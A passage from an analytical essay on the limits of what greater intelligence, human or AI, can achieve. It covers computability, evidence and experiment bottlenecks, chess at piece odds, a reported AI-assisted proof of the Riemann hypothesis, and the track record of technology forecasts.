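The limit in the last row, the halting problem, has a short proof. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H's output is "it stops" and stops if H's output is "it runs forever". H would be wrong about that program, so no such H can exist. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a related limit on proof. If a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, those axioms cannot prove or disprove every statement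 about arithmetic.

Ganguly (2025) presents Gödel's theorem and chaos together as strict bounds on algorithmic intelligence. But both bounds still allow a great deal. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, yet programmers often prove that a particular program will stop. Logic doesn't prevent a superintelligence from doing this for far more programs than people can.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, shows what an ideal reasoner would do if it had unlimited computing power:

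1. It starts with every environment that a computer program can describe, giving more weight to simpler ones.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted it well and lowers the others.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time, averaged across all the environments that remain.

AIXI doesn't need to be told to explore, because it tries something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to bring more reward than it gives up to get it. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is best only on average, and that another agent may beat it in a particular environment. AIXI also can't guess a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time.

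Nobody can build AIXI, because it isn't computable. Computable approximations exist, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. AIXI also considers only computable environments, so it can't consider one that contains AIXI, which would not be computable. Even the best reasoner that could be built must therefore fall short of AIXI, and nobody knows by how much.

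Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to judge from their six limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Each limit restricts some quantity, such as energy, time or precision, but nobody knows how much of it these feats would require. A cure for ageing doesn't need signals faster than light, but it would need experiments on living things, which might take five years or a hundred. The halting problem therefore doesn't show that AI can't cure ageing. We also can't conclude that AI could do it just because we know of no barrier, even if Deutsch is right that whatever the laws of nature permit is achievable with the right knowledge.

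### Three pictures of a falling apple

Ignorance is the limit people argue about most, because it isn't obvious how much a good reasoner could learn from a little evidence. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After six weeks people have received about four million bits, which form a picture. A second picture comes ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then physicists have worked out most of the laws of the universe shown in the pictures, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expected.

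Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used the evidence of his senses very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one bit of evidence can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking one theory out of a million equally likely ones therefore takes about 20 bits, and a single webcam frame can contain millions of bits. He complains that when people hear that something is bounded, they assume the bound is small.

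The computational physicist titotal replies that most of those bits contain no information about gravity, and that the frames fit far too many theories. An apple would fall the same way if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground simply attracted everything. To prefer Newton's theory, the reasoner would have to assume an off-screen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. Two apples side by side do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment and shield it from moving air.

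The evidence for general relativity was even harder to get. It included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found by comparing telescope observations from many decades. More frames of the apple would not have helped, since frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. At the end of the post, titotal says that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity.

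Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, while titotal mainly denies that it could have good reason to believe the theory. A reasoner that can go through enormous numbers of simple theories could plausibly think of it, especially as Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box could not tell gravity from steady acceleration. But Newton's and Einstein's theories predict falls for an apple that differ by only about a billionth of the distance. If a webcam can't detect the difference, its frames can't change the odds between the two theories. A reasoner that starts out thinking Newton's theory a million times more likely because it is simpler will still think so after three frames or three thousand.

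A better reasoner still needs evidence, but if it thought of the right theory early, it would know what to measure. A reasoner that had thought of general relativity, for example, could have asked for data on Mercury's orbit straight away. titotal also concedes that a real AI system would have far more to work with than a few pictures.

### Thinking and calendar time

Even a reasoner that knows which evidence it needs may have to wait for it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this point in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them takes months or years, since nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Likewise, he says,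 physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly underestimates what reading can achieve. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, and another set reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. The two groups of researchers had not cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 gave the idea some support. He got a new and useful idea from reading, though testing it still required a trial.

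Simulation can avoid some of the waiting. Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a simulation runs faster than reality only because it leaves something out, and that people must still check it against reality. This is true, but the omitted details may not matter. Astronomers can treat planets as single points and calculate centuries of their movements in seconds. Cells are much harder to simulate because biologists often don't know which details they can safely ignore.

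*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a better reasoner could run experiments faster and more efficiently, run more of them in parallel and choose more useful ones. Such a reasoner might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. The post also points out that the ancient Egyptians had the materials for a hot-air balloon. People lacked the idea, though, and nobody is known to have flown one until 1783.

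An imaginary example shows how ten experiments can be enough to search a thousand possibilities. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a trait, and a month-long experiment can switch off any set of genes and show whether the trait disappears. Testing one gene at a time would take about 500 months on average, or more than 40 years. Switching off half of the remaining candidates each time would take ten months. Numbering the genes in binary and running ten experiments at once, each switching off every gene with a 1 in a different digit, would take only one month, because the ten results together give the gene's number.

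No reasoner could guarantee success with nine experiments, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Any reasoner would need at least a month, because a single experiment takes that long. Switching off 500 genes at once would also probably kill a real cell.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, approaches the question as an economist would. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He therefore asks about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets achieved when a reasoner becomes more intelligent and everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can hold those returns down:

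- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, machines and other people
- a lack of data
- complexity and chaos
- human constraints, such as laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits
- the laws of physics

Four of these overlap with the limits that Genewein and colleagues describe. The human constraints do not, and they can delay progress toward an end long after someone has found a route to it.

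How much these factors matter depends on how a project's time is divided. Suppose a project takes six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. Thinking a hundred times faster would shorten it to just over four years. If the reasoner also needed only a tenth as many experiments in sequence, the project would take less than six months. Kelly's objection is therefore strong against a reasoner that only thinks faster, but much weaker against one that also designs better experiments.

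Amodei expects the second kind. He estimates that having many more talented researchers could speed up the discovery of major new tools in biology by ten times or more. As evidence, he says that a small number of people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is reasonable evidence that a lack of ideas sometimes held up discoveries, although his examples, like Yudkowsky's, are all successes.

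Amodei also thinks intelligence could find ways around most of the other limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace slow experiments on animals. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even Amodei is too cautious, and asks how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Only a law of nature would justify that confidence. But each shortcut needs testing too, and that can take as long as the experiment it was meant to replace. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. When researchers later compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more of the patients taking the drugs died.

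## How much more intelligence adds: people, games and AI systems

Limits show where the gains from intelligence must stop, but not how large the gains are before that point. These gains are hard to measure because more intelligent people usually also have more schooling and better-placed friends, so intelligence rarely varies on its own. The most useful evidence comes from people's careers, chess games in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, and recent tests of AI systems.

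### Test scores, pay and position

Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) linked the results of more than a million men, tested at about 18, to their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 5 per cent on a combination of cognitive ability, height, and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and social skill. But for every chief executive of a large company, there were more than a hundred male managers who had a better combination than the median chief executive and never ran a large company.

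Tarmo Strenze's 2007 review of long-term studies found that test scores correlated at 0.56 with later education, 0.43 with occupation and only 0.20 with income. A correlation of 0.20 means scores account for 4 per cent of the variation in income. Marc Keuschnigg and two colleagues (2023) found that, among 59,000 Swedish men, ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

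But pay is a poor measure of how hard a goal is to reach. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. Even within the top 1 per cent, those with higher mathematics scores at about 13 later produced more patents and scientific papers. So the returns to intelligence may level off for salaries but not for inventions.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence means achieving one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person ever. He attributes political power mainly to having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. His example counts against defining intelligence by results alone. A fair comparison would give each person the same resources, and Stalin would have achieved far less without a party or a secret police.

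Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that national average IQ predicts national success much better than an individual's IQ predicts that person's income. One reason is that other people get most of the benefit of a person's intelligence. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped make Britain rich. But the national figures are weak evidence that IQ causes national success, because wealth pays for the food and schooling that raise test scores, and the data from many poor countries are bad.

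Yudkowsky objects in a 2008 book chapter that all such studies compare people with people. He thinks the range from a village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. A narrow range of ability does weaken correlations. For example, if each extra standard deviation of ability raises income by 0.2 standard deviations, the correlation is 0.2. If ability varied ten times as much and the same relation continued, the correlation would be about 0.9.

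Studies of people can't settle the dispute over whether the relation would continue. Comparing species doesn't settle it either, because humans differ from chimpanzees in speech, hands and cumulative culture as well as in individual intelligence. The comparison shows that these differences together had an enormous effect, but not how much each one contributed.

### Chess without a rook

In chess, researchers can vary skill and resources separately. A stronger player who gives "odds" starts without one or more pieces. The handicap at which the two sides score equally shows how much material the extra skill can replace.

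Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself, and volunteers have adapted it to play at odds (with a handicap). On 29 November 2025, it played 19 people at a club in Jerusalem, starting most games without a rook (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela played much faster, on a home computer that ran up to twelve games at once. It won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5.

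A chess player's expected score depends on the difference between the two players' ratings. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 per cent. Leela started each game without one rook and scored 71 per cent against humans with an average rating of 2166. That is the expected score against them for a player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces.

| Handicap | Thinking time for the human | Opponents | Result |
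|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Players averaging 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, averaging 2714 | Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 |
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes a game) | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won the match 14 to 2 |
| Queen in exchange for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | Xiong won the match 20 to 14 |

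Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, also lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds programs. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong's win came in a public challenge in March 2026. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed, and only Xiong came out ahead.

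The project estimates that in slow chess, a human rated about 2400, typical of an international master, would be an even match for Leela at rook odds. At knight odds, the human would need a rating of about 2600, typical of a strong grandmaster. With a rook missing, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in slow games, so the extra thinking time helped its human opponents by nearly 600 points.

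Leela does this by exploiting human mistakes. An engine that assumed perfect replies would evaluate a position with a missing rook as lost and have little basis for choosing between moves. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that at odds, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away more material. The programmers first used a setting that makes Leela treat its opponent as weaker. They then trained networks for particular handicaps, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that these were much stronger. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another engine. Leela would almost certainly lose every game at rook odds against an opponent who never made a mistake.

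Leela's online results probably overstate its strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they win consistently, and that they copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. Prize money and long thinking times make the Jerusalem results more reliable, though many of the players were young and may have been better than their ratings.

A much more skilled player can also lose if it starts with too few pieces. One commenter on that post, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela within about ten games when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter did this mainly by exchanging pieces until Leela had few ways left to cause trouble.

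These results measure how far skill can replace resources, but only under fixed rules. Both players see the whole board, take turns and know every legal move. Neither can bring in resources from outside the game or refuse to play. Outside a game, the side with more resources can often use them to choose the kind of contest, while a cleverer side may find a move that nobody thought to forbid. Leela's odds versions had also played more than a million games by December 2025, and few real conflicts allow that much practice.

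### The essay's list, nineteen years later

Like Newcomb's article, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on MIRI's website listed ends before anyone knew whether they would be achieved, but it gave no dates.

| Promised end | Position in late 2026 | Who or what made the progress |
|---|---|---|
| A visit to Mars | Robots have landed, but no person has gone | Engineers at space agencies and companies |
| A grand unified theory of physics | No accepted theory | Physicists have candidates but lack decisive data |
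| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Proved in November 2026 | A mathematician working with an AI model |
| A cure for obesity | Effective drugs, but no cure | Hormone researchers and drug companies |
| A cure for cancer | Doctors can cure some cancers, but there is no general cure | Less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment |
| A cure for ageing | No treatment has been shown to slow ageing as a whole in people | Biologists, mostly in animals and cells |
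| A cure for stupidity | No cure, though schooling raises test scores | Teachers |

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let P(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a smooth formula that estimates it. The hypothesis implies that

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x ln(x) / (8π), for every x from 2,657 upwards

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The formula's estimate is about 38,000 too high, and the hypothesis implies that the error there is less than about 1.1 million.

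In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a new result on a related question as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

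Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Differentiation detects these repeated zeros, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

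Alpöge had the idea of combining two insights from a toy version of the problem, and he found the right setting to try it in. There, he and Claude looked for a substitute for repeated zeros in chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for primes up to X, or a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November.

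The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the proof was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step.

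Mathematicians don't yet understand the argument, and Tao expects that digesting it will take some time (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But Yudkowsky asked only for a proof in his list.

This is the strongest support his argument has received. He named the goal nineteen years in advance, and few experts saw a route to it even shortly before the proof. Mowshowitz notes that in July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus was still predicting a date in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement it was predicting 2035. The proof doesn't show what a stronger reasoner could do alone, because Alpöge chose the approach. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt.

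### The rest of the list

Human travel to Mars is mainly unaffordable, in the sense used earlier. Engineers have had outline plans since the 1950s, but nobody has paid for a spacecraft that could keep a crew alive for a return journey of two or three years. A cleverer design could lower the cost, but people would still have to build and test it.

Physicists looking for a unified theory lack data. InternetUA's *Суперрозумний ШІ не врятує людство* (2026) reports on an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that even a very powerful AI system would find such a theory without the necessary experimental results. The energies at which gravity and quantum effects should become equally important are nearly a quadrillion times higher than those in the Large Hadron Collider. A reasoner might find indirect evidence elsewhere, or it might write down the right theory but be unable to show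 that it was right.

Researchers have made more progress on obesity than on the other medical ends. In a trial with 1,961 adults, weekly injections of semaglutide reduced body weight by about 15 per cent in 68 weeks, against 2 per cent for a placebo. People who stopped taking it regained two thirds of the lost weight within a year, so the drug treats obesity but does not cure it. It came from decades of research on gut hormones, at first aimed at diabetes. An earlier drug of the same type was a copy of a molecule from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. People found this indirect route without help from modern AI.

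The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022. AI has begun to help detect cancer. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than those who worked in the usual way, and did 44 per cent less reading.

The evidence on ageing is still further from the goal of longer human life. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice. In 2025 OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned proteins that return adult cells to a youthful state, and that the new versions raised some markers of that change more than fiftyfold. The tests were on cells in a dish, and nobody knows whether the proteins would lengthen anyone's life.

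The promise of a cure for stupidity is too vague to assess properly. The nearest thing to progress is an old method, schooling. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by one to five points.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

AI was decisive for only one of the seven ends, the one where checking an answer requires no new observations. One case could be a coincidence, but Tao lists two other results, announced on the same day, that mathematicians obtained with heavy use of AI. Both show that equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and both have versions in Lean.

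Unlike checking the Riemann proof, testing whether semaglutide protects the heart meant waiting for heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, which no amount of intelligence would have made happen sooner. The trial followed 17,604 people for more than three years on average and found that the drug reduced these events by 20 per cent.

The time and resources each check takes also limit how many ideas a reasoner can try. Suppose one idea in a thousand works. Testing a thousand ideas in turn takes six weeks if each check takes an hour, but 3,000 years if each takes three years. Even if one in ten of a better reasoner's ideas worked, testing ten of them at three years each would take about 30 years. Running the trials side by side would save time, but a thousand trials as large as the one for semaglutide would need more than 17 million volunteers.

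Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, reacted to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Tests can range from an hour of computing to a decade of medical trials, so the prediction is much more plausible for some ends than for others. Quick checking isn't enough by itself either. A proof in Lean would settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, but that question was still open in late November.

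### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about superhuman AI should focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. People gained that power mostly through technology, without any great change in their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

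ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. In its first human comparison, on 200 questions, the best model lost to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The gap is roughly the same as between always giving the true outcome a probability of 72 per cent and always giving it 68 per cent.

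The institute projected from the trend that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. The 2025 results therefore fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though the gap was closing. Matching the superforecasters wouldn't refute them, since they predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better. Nobody knows how much better than the superforecasters it is possible to be, because some of what happens may be unpredictable for anyone.

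People and AI systems can misjudge the same question. Mowshowitz writes that Claude, when asked about an effort like Alpöge's, gave it a 0.05 per cent chance of success within 40 days and said any estimate above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. In follow-ups a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

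General ability added less to persuasiveness than one might expect. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. Adapting the message to the individual made little difference. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, and the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

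Machines can be more persuasive than people in online debates. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online, some against each other and some against GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates where the two sides weren't equally persuasive.

These effects are large by the standards of political persuasion, but they don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Changing a rating in a survey is much easier than making someone act against their own interests. The participants had also agreed to talk about politics for several minutes, and campaigners struggle to find people who will do that.

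### Do the returns diminish?

Cowen thinks intelligence has diminishing returns in many but not all areas. He expected AI to help with famous mathematical problems, provided they have solutions, but thinks turning discoveries into products will stay slow because of regulation, long testing and public distrust. The Riemann proof and the semaglutide trials fit this view, as does the persuasion research, where each equal gain required ten times as much computing power as the last.

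Gautam Mukunda (2026) makes a similar case in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He argues that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, and that people use it there first. Intelligence helps less with the problems that remain, such as cancer, so he thinks its power is unlikely to keep growing.

He wrote this in September 2026, after OpenAI had announced its solution to a famous problem about fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later fits his account of feedback, but it fits less well with his claim that "the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn even more", because one of the hardest problems in mathematics was solved soon after another. Slow progress on cancer supports him for now, but it can't show whether a better reasoner would find a quicker kind of test.

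Mukunda also cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory, with its famous physicists, accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. This shows that intelligence needs equipment, which also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on power. But the laboratory's share of the cost doesn't measure the physicists' contribution to the result, because the plants would have had no purpose without them, and designing the plants also took a great deal of reasoning.

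His best evidence of diminishing returns comes from Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But they measured the return from adding researchers of ordinary human ability, and more intelligent researchers might not face the same decline. Progress also continued because the industry kept hiring. Copying an AI system could add researchers much faster than hiring does, though copies that needed a laboratory would have to wait for one.

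## How to assess a claim that intelligence could reach a given end

General evidence about the returns to intelligence can't settle whether a strong reasoner could reach a particular end. People often answer confidently anyway, and they have made bad mistakes both in calling ends reachable and in calling them unreachable.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said in a speech that experiments had proved hopes of releasing energy by splitting atoms to be "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea for a chain reaction to 12 September. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then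 eight. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 10^24, enough to split every nucleus in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

Accounts of Rutherford's words differ. In one version, he said it was moonshine to talk of using atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available. That was correct, because physicists were firing protons at nuclei, which repel them, so most protons missed and the machines used far more energy than the few hits released. In another version, he thought people were unlikely ever to get useful amounts of energy this way. His experiments gave that claim much less support, because they covered only the methods physicists had tried. According to The Spectator's *Rutherford and the Atom*, he also spoke of an explosive release of atomic energy as a worrying possibility, so he may not have been sure himself.

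But Szilard had no working route either, because he knew of no element that behaved as he needed. For a while he suspected beryllium, which looked unstable because of an error in the published mass of helium. The reactions in his 1934 patent application would not have worked. He needed the fission of uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938. Even after that discovery, Enrico Fermi, a more eminent physicist, answered "Nuts!" when a colleague asked him about chain reactions. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Fermi meant that the chance of one was about 10 per cent. He led the team that produced the first chain reaction in December 1942, but one success doesn't prove that 10 per cent was a bad estimate.

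Confident predictions that broke no known law of nature have failed too. In 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, when American life expectancy was rising by about a fifth of a year annually.

### The record of technology forecasts

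Anyone can find examples for either side, so several researchers have scored whole sets of old forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of three science fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he reports that the company Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions about technology. His tables cover the predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

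| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out the unclear cases | Share correct, counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of the predictions Arb rated as difficult, Asimov and Clarke together got 24 right and 21 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky considers the overall record good enough to take careful long-range forecasts seriously. He had an interest in that conclusion, since he had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

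A forecaster's measured accuracy can vary greatly depending on who scores the predictions. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for saying in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used AI models to repeat a small part of the scoring. Their scores matched Arb's on seven of ten predictions and were generally harsher. Kurzweil's supporters have credited him with 86 per cent accuracy, but a strict check of a list that one of them cited found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 per cent.

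Official forecasts appear to do better. Since 1971 the Japanese government has regularly asked large groups of experts when particular technologies will arrive. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in the first five surveys had come true, counting partial successes and ignoring the predicted dates. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) rated forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 as highly accurate, and *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76 per cent or more, depending on the definition. By contrast, a panel of eight experts accepted as correct only about 45 of 100 forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book from 1967 (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

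These figures differ partly because scorers use different rules. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, of which three come true on time, two come true ten years late, two come half true and three fail. A strict scorer gives 30 per cent, while one who ignores dates and accepts partial successes gives 70 per cent. The predictions also differ in difficulty. Experts forecasting the next step in an already funded programme have an easier task than a novelist imagining life in fifty years.

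People seem to be better at judging what is possible than when it will happen. *Futurism's Track Record* offers this as an impression from reading many old predictions, and adds that educated opinion usually underestimates what will become feasible. Experts in the Japanese surveys have predicted some advances too early and others too late. In every survey, they have moved back the expected date of a method for preventing the spread of cancer. In 1997 they expected farm animals to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep just after the experts answered.

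Modern forecasters, who state probabilities, also make both kinds of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the experts' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times too high. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended current trends.

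General optimism or doubt is a poor substitute for examining the particular end. Claims about what is possible also need to be assessed separately from claims about when it will happen.

### Questions to ask

The first step is to establish exactly what the end is. "Cure ageing" could mean adding five healthy years or stopping people from ever growing old, and evidence for the first may be no evidence for the second. Six questions then help in assessing the claim.

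1. **Does natural law permit it?** If it doesn't, intelligence can't help, but anyone who says so should name the law that rules out every method.
2. **Does anything in nature already do it?** A working example proves that the end is possible, but only for materials and conditions like those in the example.
3. **What is missing: thought, data, materials, time or other people's consent?** A better reasoner supplies thought directly. It can supply the others only by finding ways to get them or do without them.
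4. **How many steps must happen in the physical world, and how long does each take?** Adding up the steps that have to follow one another gives a minimum time, however fast the reasoner thinks.
5. **Can anyone check partial success cheaply?** Without such checks, a reasoner can't tell a promising start from a dead end and has to search almost blindly.
6. **What result would count against the claim?** If its supporters could explain away any result, no experiment can tell us whether they are right.

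Consent is easy to overlook because it isn't a technical problem. In the State of AI Report's *Predictions*, the forecasters scored 57 per cent on 69 one-year forecasts, with half credit for partial successes. They were better at predicting technology and the actions of its builders than the actions of governments and dealmakers.

Four cases give very different answers to these questions.

| | Reading a closed Herculaneum scroll | A city's weather on a named day in two months | A treatment that stops ageing | Self-replicating molecular machines |
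|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | Permits it | Probably rules it out | No known barrier | Permits some kinds |
| Example in nature | None | None | Some animals age very little | Bacteria, which consist of soft materials and water |
| Main thing missing | At first, a way to find the ink; now, scans and labour | A signal that lasts two months | Data and time | The first working tools |
| Slowest physical step | Scanning each scroll | None for a test on past weather | Trials in people | Building and testing each tool |
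| Cheap partial check | Yes, Greek letters | Yes, past weather | Only weak ones | Simulations, but few experiments |
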